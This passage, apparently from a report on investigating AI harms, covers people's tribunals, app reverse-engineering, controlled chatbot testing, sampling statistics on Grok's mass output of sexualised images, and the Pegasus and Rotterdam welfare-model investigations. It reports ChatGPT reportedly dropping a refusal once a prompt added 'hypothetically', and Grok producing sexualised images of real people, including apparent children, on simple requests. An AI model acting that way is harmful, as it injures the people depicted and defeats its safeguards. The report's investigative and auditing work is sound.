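| Genocide by transferring children | The state took thousands of children from their families | The law was too undeveloped to say whether this qualified |

These refusals are good evidence of the panel's care, since it had heard harrowing testimony about deaths in custody and could easily have called them murder. If a tribunal convicts on every count, a reader cannot tell how it would have treated a weak one.

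But a panel can be careful about most charges and still go too far on one. The Uyghur Tribunal found genocide solely on the ground that China had imposed measures to prevent births. It relied partly on Zenz's projection that there would be 2.6 to 4.6 million fewer Uyghurs in 2040 than otherwise, and treated these unborn people as the "part" of the group that China intended to destroy. The panel acknowledged that this might be the first public, evidence-based finding of genocide on that ground. Human Rights Watch had concluded that China was committing crimes against humanity, but said it had not documented genocidal intent.

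The panel used the phrase "beyond reasonable doubt" for both its torture finding and its genocide finding. The torture finding rests on many consistent accounts of what guards did. The genocide finding also depends on an inference about the leadership's purpose and a new reading of the law, so readers have reason to be less sure of it.

Despite this restraint, the Chinese embassy in London called the tribunal and its conclusions "mere clumsy shows", according to PBS's *Independent UK body says China committed genocide against Uighurs in Xinjiang*. An accused party can dismiss a careful tribunal as easily as a careless one, so the care is for readers who have not made up their minds.

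### Two hearings on technology companies

The Court of the Citizens of the World, a civil society body, held the Social Media Tribunal (2025) in Berlin over six days in March 2025. The three judges were Shira Scheindlin, a former US federal judge, Herta Däubler-Gmelin, a former German justice minister, and Karnika Seth, an Indian cyber law specialist. They considered testimony from 24 witnesses, including bereaved parents, victims of online abuse, security experts and people who had worked in the industry.

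Unusually, the platforms had defence counsel, two partners from the law firm Steptoe. They argued that freedom of speech justified leaving some material online, and that companies are not responsible for their users' crimes. The judges rejected both arguments, but they at least had to answer them in the verdict.

Defence counsel had agreed to cover only certain topics, and had expressly excluded the persecution of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in Myanmar. The judges nevertheless recommended that a court with jurisdiction consider fining Facebook for its part in that persecution, though nobody had defended the company on this charge, perhaps the gravest in the case. The organisers' summary of the tribunal lists the limits on the defence, with a note that the defence asked for them to be included.

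The tribunal's rules set a standard of "reasonable grounds to believe", well below the one Nice's panel used. Under that standard, the judges found that the platforms "knowingly and intentionally" allowed or failed to remove unlawful or inappropriate content. Elsewhere in the judgment they referred to the "preponderance" of the evidence, a higher standard, or stated findings without qualification. A reader cannot tell whether the judges were surer of some findings than of others.

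The inference about intention is especially weak. The platforms' terms of use banned hate speech and threats, yet such posts stayed up, and the judges took this as at least circumstantial evidence that the companies meant to allow them. The posts could also have stayed up because a filter failed or too few moderators read the language. The judges also found negligence, which those explanations might still support.

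The verdict is too broad as well. It covers Facebook, X, YouTube, Discord, Snapchat, Instagram, TikTok, Reddit and "many others", mostly without separating them. Evidence about Facebook in Myanmar does not show what Reddit did. The judges also found that platforms had made "no effort" to protect children from harmful content, but Instagram had introduced restricted accounts for teenagers six months earlier, which was an effort, though it may have been inadequate.

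The Irish hearing was smaller and less like a court, with no charge, defence or verdict. The campaign group Uplift held it on October 22, 2024, and described it in *The People's Inquiry on Big Tech Harms* (2024). In one day, a panel of five experts heard from 15 named witnesses on subjects from children's health to the electricity that data centres use. The panel was to write a report for the next government, and Uplift planned to put the experts' questions to company executives afterwards. In an account published six weeks after the hearing, before the panel had written its report, Uplift accused the companies of harvesting personal data and censoring what people see, and asked readers to sign a petition against the companies' algorithms.

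Some of the testimony was more careful than the framing. Jennifer Waters, a political researcher, explained that anyone could attach several unverified credit cards to one political advertising account on Meta's platforms, which might let foreign money in. She added that she was not saying this had happened, only that she could not refute people who said it had. An inquiry should keep such qualifications when it writes up its findings.

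Both hearings were about platforms in general, although the algorithms that choose what each user sees came up at both. A tribunal on a chatbot or an AI agent could borrow their format but would need a much narrower question.

### Designing a tribunal on an AI system

Organisers with a cause should not choose the judges themselves. Free Press Unlimited, a Dutch group that in 2021 helped set up a people's tribunal on the murder of journalists, had an independent body select the judges, as its legal adviser Jasmijn de Zeeuw explains in Justice Info's *People's tribunals* (2024). An AI tribunal should have at least one member who can read a log. The Uyghur Tribunal let members with special expertise explain technical points to their colleagues, but otherwise required them to act like jurors and rely on the evidence. A similar rule would help keep an engineer on an AI panel from becoming an expert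 witness whom nobody gets to question.

Panel members will usually know the accused's reputation. An earlier tribunal that Nice chaired, on forced organ harvesting in China, tried to set reputation aside by treating the evidence as if it concerned an imaginary country with the best human rights record. Members judging an AI company could ask whether they would accept the same evidence against a company they admired. Nice also objects to robes, because they suggest the wearer has the authority of a state.

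**The charge.** Russell first announced that he would try President Lyndon Johnson and other American leaders. Sweden and Denmark agreed to host the hearings only if no charges were brought against individual officials, so the tribunal judged the government instead. The journalists' tribunal also charged states rather than people, which avoided having lawyers defend individuals they had never spoken to. An AI tribunal should charge the company, name one system and set the dates. Nice's panel let the evidence determine the charges by identifying the factual topics before asking its lawyers which crimes might be relevant. This makes a panel less likely to look only for facts that fit an offence.

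**Counsel for the absent party.** The organ-harvesting tribunal considered appointing a lawyer to argue China's side and decided against it. China had barely stated a position, and the lawyer would have had no access to Chinese witnesses or documents. A weak defence might also have made the accusations look stronger than they were. These are good reasons, but they apply less well to AI companies, which often set out their position in court filings and public statements. In the Raine case, for example, a lawyer could have argued from OpenAI's claim that ChatGPT had repeatedly directed the teenager to seek help. An AI tribunal should therefore usually appoint a lawyer to argue the company's side, and let the lawyer contest every charge it intends to make a finding on. It should also make clear that the company did not instruct the lawyer.

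**Cross-examination.** Counsel without the company's records can still ask a witness for the whole conversation instead of selected screenshots, and ask what else was happening in the user's life at the time. Bereaved relatives may find such questions cruel, so the panel could ask the most sensitive ones itself, in private. It still has to ask them, because the company's lawyers will if the case reaches court. If a witness's account can be checked only against the company's logs, the panel can follow the Uyghur precedent and leave that account out of its findings.

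**Witness protection.** Organisers can come under pressure as well as witnesses. In March 2021 China imposed sanctions on the Uyghur Tribunal and its chair, and two legal experts who had been willing to help the panel withdrew because their involvement could have exposed other people to the sanctions. In an AI case, the most vulnerable witnesses are likely to be employees who have signed confidentiality agreements. A tribunal cannot give them immunity, and should tell them so before they speak. It can withhold their names, as the Berlin tribunal did for a woman whose intimate images were stolen from her account. But readers cannot assess the motives of someone they know nothing about, so the panel should at least learn the witness's identity, publish a general description of their job, and look for documents that support their testimony.

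**Publication of the evidence.** The Russell Tribunal's organisers published its proceedings, and the English edition, *Against the Crime of Silence* (Duffett, 1968), is more than 650 pages long. The Uyghur Tribunal undertook to publish both the evidence it relied on and the material it considered but did not use. The unused material is particularly valuable because critics can use it to check whether the panel ignored inconvenient evidence. For an AI tribunal, that material would include the conversations in which the chatbot behaved well.

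### What testimony can prove about an AI system

Witnesses are most useful for describing the harm itself. Nicola Harteveld told the Berlin tribunal about her daughter, who killed herself after online bullying. A parent can describe a child's health and friendships, when her behaviour changed and what she said about it, most of which no log contains.

A tribunal will find it harder to establish whether the system caused the harm. A parent's account can show that the bullying came before the decline and can help rule out other explanations, but it cannot show whether an algorithm recommended the worst posts to the child, or what would have happened if it had not. For that, the tribunal needs the platform's records and probably a psychiatrist's opinion. Even then, it may be able to conclude only that the system contributed to the harm.

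Transcripts are better evidence of what the system said or did than users' memories are. People tend to remember the gist of a conversation better than its wording, and the wording can decide a dispute about a chatbot. A user who kept an export of the chat can explain it and confirm where it came from. Without an export, the user's memory may support a finding that the chatbot discussed suicide, but rarely a finding about the exact advice it gave.

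Former employees can sometimes explain why a system behaved as it did, while users can say almost nothing about it. Sophie Zhang, who had worked at Facebook, told the Social Media Tribunal that the company knew about fake accounts tied to politicians and often refused to act. If her account is accurate, it is direct evidence of what the company knew and decided, so it is also relevant to who was responsible. An engineer could similarly testify that managers had shortened a safety test, but could not explain a particular reply from memory, because nobody watches a model produce each answer.

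The Uyghur Tribunal ran into this limit with an AI system. Police in Xinjiang use software called the Integrated Joint Operations Platform, which combines surveillance data and flags people for "irregularities" such as often avoiding the front door. Former detainees could describe the surveillance, their arrest and their treatment, but they could not know whether the software had flagged them. The evidence that officials used its data to select whole categories of residents for detention came from Chinese intelligence briefings leaked to journalists.

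## Testing and sampling a system from outside

Investigators can study an AI system without a witness, a leak or the company's permission. They can take apart an app's code, send the system inputs they choose, sample its public outputs, or collect conversations that users volunteer. These methods mostly establish what a system does. They sometimes help explain why, but they rarely show whether the system caused a particular harm, and almost never show who in the company made the decisions.

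### Taking apart the Xinjiang police app

Two years before the Uyghur Tribunal's hearings, Human Rights Watch examined the phone app that officials use to communicate with Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform and worked out from it much of what the platform looks for.

Much of an app's design, including its forms and menus, is stored on the user's phone, so anyone with a copy can try to extract it. The investigator notes the version, turns the program back into something close to readable code, rebuilds as many screens as possible and reads the code behind the others. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* used this method. The group obtained the app in early 2018 and brought in Cure53, a Berlin security company, to take apart version 2.1.2.7762, dated November 20, 2017. It then showed the screens to someone who knew the app, and that person recognised it. This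 check mattered because a copy obtained in secret could be a fake.

The screens were direct evidence of what the authorities had told officials to look for. The app listed 36 types of people for special attention and 51 "suspicious" internet tools, including WhatsApp. It sent officials to question people who had stayed abroad "for too long". Much of the system seemed to run on simple rules, such as telling officials to investigate if a car's driver was not its registered owner. The code was therefore evidence of why the system flagged people, which outside methods seldom provide. Human Rights Watch also identified the app's developer, which a state-owned military contractor fully owned at the time. This supported a limited claim about responsibility.

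Human Rights Watch had no username and did not connect to the servers, and it called the central system "largely a black box". It could prove that an official would see a certain form, but not how many people the platform had flagged, or whether any particular detainee was among them.

An app can also contain code that nobody uses. Human Rights Watch first reported that the app used Face++, a face recognition product, to compare people with their ID photos. Megvii, which owns Face++, checked its access logs and replied that nobody had ever actively used the account in the code. Human Rights Watch (2019) then confirmed that the Face++ code was in the log-in function and did not work, and corrected the report. The investigators had read the code for months, but they found the mistake only after Megvii checked its logs.

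This method would reveal less about most chatbots, because the model usually runs on the company's servers and the phone app does little more than send and display text. Even when a company publishes the model, investigators get billions of numbers rather than a list of rules.

### Sending controlled inputs

In a controlled test, investigators write their prompts before they see any replies. They open a new account so that details stored about an earlier user do not affect the results. They record the date, the product, the settings and any model version the company displays. They send each prompt several times and keep every reply. Ideally, someone who does not know which prompt produced which reply then grades the replies.

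Most of the prompts should resemble what real users send, because a patient tester can get almost any chatbot to misbehave. If that takes 200 attempts and a page of convoluted instructions, the result is fair evidence that a determined person can defeat the safeguards, but poor evidence of what an ordinary teenager would see.

In January 2026, nine Reuters reporters ran a more realistic test on Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and that has its own account on the social network X. They uploaded clothed photos of themselves and one another, and asked Grok to show the people in sexually provocative or humiliating poses. In the first batch, Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had given it a warning about the person in the photo.

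The 82% rate applies to those requests in mid-January. It does not measure what Grok did at New Year or what share of its users got such images. X restricted the undressing of real people on January 14, the day the test began, but the restriction did not cover Grok's separate app and website. Interpreting a test from that week therefore requires knowing which product the testers used.

Testers can also change one thing at a time, which gives some evidence of why a system behaves as it does. In the Tumbler Ridge case, ChatGPT reportedly refused to write a campus attack scenario until the user added the word "hypothetically". A tester could send the request 50 times with the word and 50 times without it. If the chatbot complied 40 times with the word and twice without it, the word almost certainly made the difference. One attempt with the word and one without would prove very little, because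 replies vary at random. Even the 100-request test could not show which part of the system was at fault.

A system can pass every test and still produce many failures in use. Suppose a chatbot gives no dangerous replies in 300 independent tests. If its true failure rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no failures would be 0.99 to the power of 300, or about 5%. The result is therefore good evidence against a rate much above 1%, but a rate of 0.5% could easily go undetected. At that rate, a service that handles a million such conversations a day would give 5,000 dangerous replies daily. Rewording one question 300 times does not produce 300 independent tests, because the model may respond to every version in the same way.

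### The arithmetic of a sample

If a system posts its outputs in public, investigators can measure what it did for real users. They define the set of outputs to study, draw a random sample, decide what counts as harmful and classify each item. Large samples take people too long to read, so an AI model often classifies the items and people check some of its work.

Suppose the model flags 50 of 1,000 sampled outputs, a rate of 5%. The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 ÷ 1,000), or about ±1.4 percentage points. That margin accounts for chance variation in which outputs were sampled, but not for outputs the model wrongly flagged or missed.

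Precision is the share of flagged items that belong in the category. Recall is the share of items in the category that the model flags. If precision is 0.8, then 40 of the 50 flagged outputs are harmful. If recall is 0.9, those 40 are 90% of the harmful outputs in the sample, so there are about 44 in total and the corrected rate is about 4.4%. For a million outputs, the correction lowers the estimate from 50,000 harmful outputs to about 44,000.

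Investigators can estimate precision by checking the 50 flagged items. Recall is harder to estimate because the four or five missed items are somewhere among the 950 that the model passed. A check of 100 of those would more likely than not find none.

Precision also drops sharply when the category is rare. If a model catches 90% of harmful images and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, about 99% of its flags are right when half of all images are harmful, but only about 31% are right when one image in 200 is harmful. People therefore need to check the flagged items when counting something rare, even if the model did well in a test on a more even mix.

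### Counting Grok's images

X introduced one-click photo editing with Grok in late December 2025, and many users asked Grok to undress the people in other users' photos. Grok's account posted the results publicly, so outsiders could count them. The most quoted figures come from the Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026). Bouchaud (2026) had already published a smaller analysis, *Grok Unleashed*, for AI Forensics, a European research group. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) made a separate estimate for The New York Times in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*.

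| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Bouchaud | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images classified | Random sample of 20,000, December 29 to January 8 | 20,000 collected without a content filter, December 25 to January 1 | 525,000, January 1 to 7 |
| Method | AI model; people reviewed images of apparent children | Google's Gemini model | One AI model to find women, another to find sexual content |
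| Evidence on error | F1 score of 95% | Manual check of 100 images | Manual check of a selection |
| Main result | 12,995 sexualised (65%) | 53% showed people in minimal attire | At least 41% sexualised women |
| Children | 101 sexualised images (0.5%) | 2% showed people who looked 18 or younger; 30 images showed young women or girls in minimal attire | No separate count |
| Extrapolated total | 3,002,712 sexualised images, 23,338 of them of children, out of 4.6 million | None | At least 1.8 million out of 4.4 million |

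The percentages differ partly because the groups counted different things, so all three findings could be right. Bouchaud looked for minimal attire such as underwear and bikinis. The Center for Countering Digital Hate also counted sexual poses and images of sexual fluids. The newspaper counted only women and used a conservative method.

The figure of 3,002,712 is far less exact than it looks, and "about three million" is a fair summary. Because the 20,000 images were drawn at random, sampling error is only about 30,000 in either direction. The classifier, which Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026) identifies as OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, is a much larger source of error. Its F1 score of 95% is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it doesn't show how many of the errors were false positives and how many were missed images. If the model did as well on this sample as in the test that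 produced the score, the corrected total would be about 2.7 million if all the errors were false positives, or 3.3 million if all were missed images.

The estimate for children is less certain because it scales up only 101 images. Sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000. Manual review should have removed many false alarms, but it could not recover images that the AI-assisted search had missed, and little is known about how many such searches miss. *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild* (2025) offered 10,000 labelled images for testing such tools because no comparable benchmark seemed to exist. Apparent age is also partly a matter of judgment, especially when the person shown is invented.

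Bouchaud's figures have different weaknesses. A manual check of 100 images has a margin of about ten points at a rate of 53%, so it could have caught only a large error. The report's details also imply a rate slightly below the headline figure, since 55% of the 94% of images that showed a person is about 52% of all images. More importantly, most of the sample predates the surge. By the newspaper's count, Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before December 31 and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Bouchaud did not claim that the results held beyond the data collected, and the sample does not justify applying the 53% rate to the millions of images posted later.

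Bouchaud had users' requests, which the larger study lacked. Some teenagers had posted pictures of themselves with harmless prompts, and other people then asked Grok for sexualised versions. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not collect prompts or original photos, and said it could not tell which images Grok had made without the subject's consent or which it had made from text alone.

### How the figures changed in the retelling

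Others soon dropped that caution. The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), an AI-written database entry, described all three million images as non-consensual. Many surely were, but the study had not measured consent. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, wrote of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material. This treated the middle of a range as its minimum and applied a legal term to a category that could include a child in swimwear.

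AI Forensics also misstated its own earlier findings. Bouchaud had collected 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok and found that at least a quarter asked for an image. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) described all 50,000 as posts "prompting Grok for image generation". It also said that 2% of the images showed people who looked under 18, where the first report had said 18 or younger. A footnote did warn that these people were not necessarily in minimal attire. Anyone using such a figure should check in the first report what the researchers counted.

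### Challenges to the counts

Other outsiders got different numbers. Copyleaks, a company that detects AI content, saw roughly one non-consensual sexualised image a minute on December 31, according to Indicator. Copyleaks called its estimate conservative and counted only non-consensual images in the stream it observed. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's total works out at 190 sexualised images a minute. The researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day of Grok's output and found up to 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or about 112 a minute, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*. Oh also calculated that 85% of Grok's images were sexualised, TechSpot reported.

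The conflict over the total number of images is harder to resolve, and every extrapolation depends on that total. Firstpost reported that Peryton Intelligence, a digital forensics firm, had found a peak of nearly 200,000 image requests in a day. A total of 4.6 million images over 11 days averages about 418,000 a day, about twice that peak. Peryton may have counted a narrower kind of request, or one request may have produced several images. If neither is true, one of the figures is badly wrong. The newspaper took its total from Tweet Binder, a company that collects posts on X, and Engadget was told that such services often have reliable data because they use X's official data connection. X could settle the matter from its logs.

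Musk and his companies have mostly not addressed what outside researchers found. Musk denied being aware of "any naked underage images" from Grok, but the Center for Countering Digital Hate had counted a much wider category than nudity. Robins-Early (2026) reported his denial, along with a child sexual abuse survivor's allegation that Grok had turned photos of her into new illegal images. *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reported that in November 2026 X blamed people who had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" in Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool. That may be true of the most explicit material, but AI Forensics found that simple, direct requests were enough to get sexualised images from Grok's account on X.

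On balance, this evidence supports the claim that Grok posted millions of sexualised images within about ten days. The newspaper's conservative figure is 1.8 million. The evidence is weaker on why Grok did so. Plain prompts worked, which shows that the safeguards did not block them, but not whether xAI had left the safeguards weak on purpose. To assess harm, investigators would need to hear from the people in the pictures.

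The counts also leave out whatever Grok produced privately in its app and on its website. Public sampling also depends on the platform allowing it. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, wrote that X had blocked research by the group AlgorithmWatch into sexualized images, and that Musk had sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate over earlier work with X's data.

### Collecting conversations from users

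For private chats, investigators can ask users to donate their records. A donor downloads an export of their account, deletes conversations they do not want to share, and runs a program on their own computer that removes names and addresses. They send the rest with written consent that states who may read it and for how long. The investigators hash the file on arrival and keep the donor's contact details separately. Removing names is rarely enough, because people tell chatbots about their illnesses and about relatives and colleagues who have not consented to the donation.

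A donated export is good evidence of what the system told that donor, but it provides little evidence of why. Investigators can interview the donor about what happened next, so donation is more useful than the other outside methods for assessing a claim about harm.

People who donate their conversations differ from typical users. Suppose that 30 of 400 donors, or 7.5%, had received a dangerous reply. If users who received one were five times as likely to donate as other users, the true share among all users would be only about 1.6%. Donations can also understate the share, because people may be too ashamed to hand over their worst conversations, and users who have died cannot volunteer theirs. Recruiting 40,000 donors in the same way would reduce the margin of error but not the bias.

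The same caution applies to conversations that researchers find themselves. AI Forensics analysed 2,000 user conversations with Grok and reported that the overwhelming majority of the content involved nudity, sexual activity, political deepfakes or people who might be minors. The conversations can prove that Grok produced this material, but without knowing how they were collected, a reader cannot treat them as representative of how most people use Grok.

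### From "can produce" to "did produce"

Both a system and the people using it can change between an event and its investigation. By January 13 and 14, the share of Grok's public images showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10%, from about half at the turn of the year. AI Forensics plausibly took this as a sign of new safeguards, but X had also limited image generation to paying subscribers on January 9. Verified users had made 22% of the images before that date and virtually all of them afterwards. Some of the fall may therefore have come from different users making different requests. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have needed to send Grok the same prompts before and after the fall.

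Suppose a woman says that Grok made a sexualised picture of her on January 2 and that the post has since disappeared. The sampling studies make her account plausible because they show that Grok was posting enormous numbers of such pictures that week. The Reuters test shows that Grok still produced similar pictures on request two weeks later, but neither the studies nor the test includes her picture. A forger could have read the same studies, or used Grok to make a convincing example afterwards.

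An investigator may be able to check her case another way. Engadget reported that the Center for Countering Digital Hate found images still available at their direct web addresses after X removed the posts. If she or a friend kept the address, the investigator could capture the file and look for other evidence of its date. For a picture made privately in the app, an outsider would need the user's copy or xAI's log.

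## Working from leaked documents and data as a group of newsrooms

Outside testers cannot see the documents and data that a company or public agency keeps on its own machines. Reporters sometimes get this material through a leak, a public records request or an official's mistake. It may be forged, incomplete or not what its source believes it is, so most of the work comes after a newsroom obtains it. In large investigations, several newsrooms now often share that work.

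One newsroom or non-profit usually obtains the material and then looks for partners, perhaps because the files concern people in countries where it has no reporters. The partners agree on a publication date and agree to keep the material secret until then. They work on encrypted copies, and only named people get access. Separate teams check whether the files are authentic, identify the people in them, and compare the contents with witness accounts and other records. Specialists who took no part in the analysis review the method. Before publication, reporters send the findings to the company or agency and ask for a response. All the partners then publish at the same time.

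Working as a group makes a story hard to suppress, because a threat against one newsroom does not stop the others. But 17 articles based on the same analysis still count as only one source.

### The Pegasus Project

Pegasus is spyware that the Israeli company NSO Group sells to governments. It can read a phone's messages and turn on its microphone. Although Pegasus is not an AI system, the 2021 investigation into it is a useful precedent because the newsrooms had a second laboratory check their forensic findings.

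Amnesty International and Forbidden Stories, a journalism non-profit, gained access to a leaked list of more than 50,000 phone numbers that they believed NSO's customers had selected for surveillance. Forbidden Stories coordinated more than 80 journalists from 17 media organisations, according to its *About the Pegasus Project* (2021). The list contained no names, but reporters matched more than 1,000 of the numbers to their owners.

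Amnesty's Security Lab then examined phones whose numbers were on the list. iPhones keep records of the websites they visit and the programs that use the network, and the lab looked for suspicious events close together in time. Amnesty International's *Forensic Methodology Report* (2021) gives the example of Omar Radi, a Moroccan journalist. At 14:45:53 on February 11, 2019, his phone recorded an address on a server that Amnesty had linked to Pegasus. One second later a settings file changed, probably to stop the phone from sending crash reports to Apple. Two seconds after that, a program called "bh" ran. Researchers had already found references to "bh" in Pegasus code from a 2016 attack on Ahmed Mansoor, a human rights defender in the United Arab Emirates.

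The lab examined 67 phones and found traces of Pegasus on 37. It concluded that 23 of those had been infected and that 14 showed signs of an attempt. The tests on the other 30 were inconclusive, in several cases because the owner had replaced the phone. OCCRP, a network of investigative reporters that took part in the project, published these figures. Forbidden Stories wrote that the analyses had confirmed an infection or attempt "in 85% of cases, or 37 in total", but 37 of 67 is 55%. For 37 to be 85%, the total would have to be about 44 phones, perhaps those that still held usable records. Forbidden Stories did not explain which phones it had counted.

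Neither percentage applies to the whole list, because the lab could examine a phone only if the reporters had identified its owner and the owner agreed to a test.

Amnesty and Forbidden Stories asked Citizen Lab, a research centre at the University of Toronto, to review the work. Citizen Lab received backups of several phones and a description of the method, but was not told whose phones they were. Its *Independent Peer Review of Amnesty International's Forensic Methods for Identifying Pegasus Spyware* (2021) confirmed infections in four backups and judged the method sound. Citizen Lab had also compiled its own list of Pegasus program names, which included 28 of the 45 names on Amnesty's list. It had never seen any of the 45 in a legitimate app.

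This strongly supports the method, but not all 37 phones were examined a second time. The laboratories were also not entirely independent of each other, because they had exchanged lists of suspected Pegasus web domains in July 2020. A mistake in those lists could have misled both. Citizen Lab disclosed the exchange, and Amnesty published its software, about 700 domains, and the traces from individual phones, so other specialists could check for such a mistake.

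The leaked list was much weaker evidence by itself. OCCRP acknowledged that the partners could not prove who had compiled it, how, or why, and that a number's presence did not mean that anyone had hacked the phone. The best evidence of a connection with Pegasus was the timing. On 27 phones, Amnesty found 84 traces that closely matched the times when the numbers appeared on the list. Of these, 59 came within 20 minutes, including 15 within one minute. A list with no connection to the spyware would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

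NSO denied that the numbers were targets. Its lawyers thought the numbers might come from lookups in the Home Location Register, a database that mobile networks use to see, for example, whether a phone is switched on. OCCRP's *NSO Group Responds* also records NSO's complaint that the reporting relied on "uncorroborated theories". The partners replied that both accounts of the list could be true, since a customer might look up a phone before attacking it. That explanation is plausible, and the traces on the 37 phones don't depend on whether it is right.

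The phones also could not show which government had ordered an attack. Reporters inferred the likely customers mainly from where the numbers on the list clustered, which is much less direct evidence than a program running on someone's phone.

### Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

Between 2017 and 2021, the Dutch city of Rotterdam used a machine learning model to decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model used 315 pieces of information about each person to calculate a risk score between 0 and 1. Officials ranked the city's roughly 30,000 recipients by score and investigated about 1,000 of the highest-scoring people each year. In some investigations officials only reviewed documents, but in others they visited people's homes and counted the toothbrushes.

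Lighthouse Reports, an investigative non-profit, wanted the code, the finished model and its training data. It made more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries, according to its *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023). Rotterdam was the only one of dozens of cities that agreed to share its code. The city handed over the model about a year later, when it faced a possible court case.

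Rotterdam refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and sent a file of charts instead. When the reporters opened the code behind the charts, they found real records of individual people, without names or postcodes. The city confirmed that it had disclosed the records by accident, which also authenticated them, and asked the reporters to delete them. After consulting privacy experts and media lawyers, the reporters restricted access to the data and decided to delete it only after publication. *Suspicion Machines Methodology* (Braun, Constantaras and colleagues) describes the mistake and the reporters' reasons for using the data.

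The reporters ran two kinds of test. In the first, they scored the 12,707 people in the training data, counted the top 10% of scores as high risk, as the city did, and compared groups. This showed which groups scored higher, but not why. For example, women might score higher than men because they were women, or because more of them were young.

To separate these explanations, the reporters made two copies of the data. They set everyone's gender to male in one copy and female in the other, left everything else alone, and ran both copies through the model. Any difference between a person's two scores must come from the gender entry.

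When the reporters changed only gender, people were about 1.25 times as likely to count as high risk if they were listed as women rather than men. When the reporters changed the roughly 20 entries that measured language, people were about 2.2 times as likely to count as high risk with poor Dutch as with good Dutch. Age had the largest effect of any single characteristic, with younger people scoring higher. The reporters also combined characteristics into profiles, and a migrant mother was more than five times as likely to count as high risk as a single Dutch man.

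The results for parents show why the second test was necessary. In the real records, parents appeared in the high-risk group about 1.7 times as often as expected from their numbers. When the reporters changed everyone's record to show one child and left everything else the same, the figure was only 1.09. Most of the difference therefore came from other characteristics common among parents, such as a past relationship.

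The tests could not show whether the groups with higher scores actually broke the rules more often, because the city withheld the outcomes of its investigations. The data was also unrepresentative. About half the people in it had broken a rule, compared with about 21% in a random sample of recipients, and it included only 52 people under 27, when a representative set would have had about 880. This is a serious flaw in the model, since it relied so heavily on age, and it means the reporters' exact ratios might differ for the whole population. The reporters repeated the tests on artificial data and got mostly similar results. Ten outside specialists reviewed their method.

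The city's own evaluation found the model 50% more accurate than random selection, so one of the reviewers, the AI ethicist Margaret Mitchell, went a little too far in calling its performance "essentially random guessing". If random checks find a violation in 21% of cases, an improvement of that size would raise the figure to about 32%. More than two-thirds of the people investigated would still have done nothing wrong.

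Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and told the reporters it had reached similar conclusions from its own tests. It had changed the model's variables four times before suspending it in 2021. The city's director of income, Annemarie de Rotte, said it had given the reporters "maximum insight" partly so that it could learn from others, but it declined to share details of the replacement it was developing. Accenture said it had delivered a "startup model" and its contract had ended in 2018, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), a reprint of the story Lighthouse Reports published with WIRED.

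The newsrooms divided the remaining work. Vers Beton, a local publication, helped trace people the model had flagged, and Follow the Money, a Dutch investigative outlet, examined the model's design. The interviews provided evidence of harm that was not available from the model file.

Other journalists made mistakes in retelling the story. Feathers (2023), in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, wrote that Rotterdam had used the model to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. The model chose whom to investigate, and investigators could then cut or stop payments. MIT Technology Review later wrote that the 2023 investigation had forced the city to suspend the model, but the city had suspended it two years before the investigation.

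Feathers describes how rare such access is. In Michigan, a fraud detection system wrongly denied tens of thousands of people unemployment benefits. A decade after its launch, a lawyer for some of them still did not know whether he had ever seen the algorithm. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American campaign group, obtained contracts that required a vendor to test its fraud software, but agencies would not release the results. Records laws also apply mainly to public bodies. Reporters can sometimes use them to get access to a model that a city uses, but the laws give them no right to access a private company's chatbot.

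### Amsterdam runs the reporters' tests

In January 2023, Lighthouse Reports asked Amsterdam for similar material about Smart Check, a model the city was developing to pick out welfare applications that needed investigation. Amsterdam complied immediately. It had consulted outside experts, left out characteristics such as gender and nationality, and chosen a type of model that people can interpret fairly easily. It believed it had built a fair system.

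This time the reporters also got evidence about outcomes. Privacy law prevented Amsterdam from giving them applicants' records, so they wrote the tests, city staff ran them on the real data, and the city returned only totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this as apparently the first arrangement of its kind. It protects applicants, but the reporters had to trust the city they were investigating, which could have changed the totals. They saw no sign of that, and the results largely agreed with unpublished city reports, though they found that the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results.

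The totals showed that Amsterdam's first model was biased against foreigners on most but not all measures. The figures below come from Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants whom the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants whom it flagged wrongly | 13.7% | 17.7% |
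| Share flagged among those who did not need investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was far more likely to flag a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate than a Dutch applicant in the same position, but its flags against Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrong. Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it chose to equalise the share of all applicants wrongly flagged across groups. It reweighted past cases and retrained the model, which largely removed the difference by nationality.

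The city then tried the model on live applications in 2023, and the bias changed direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than foreigners, and women 22% more often than men. It also increased the number of investigations without getting much better at finding applications that deserved one. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a reprint of the MIT Technology Review story, reports that the pilot included nearly 1,600 applications.

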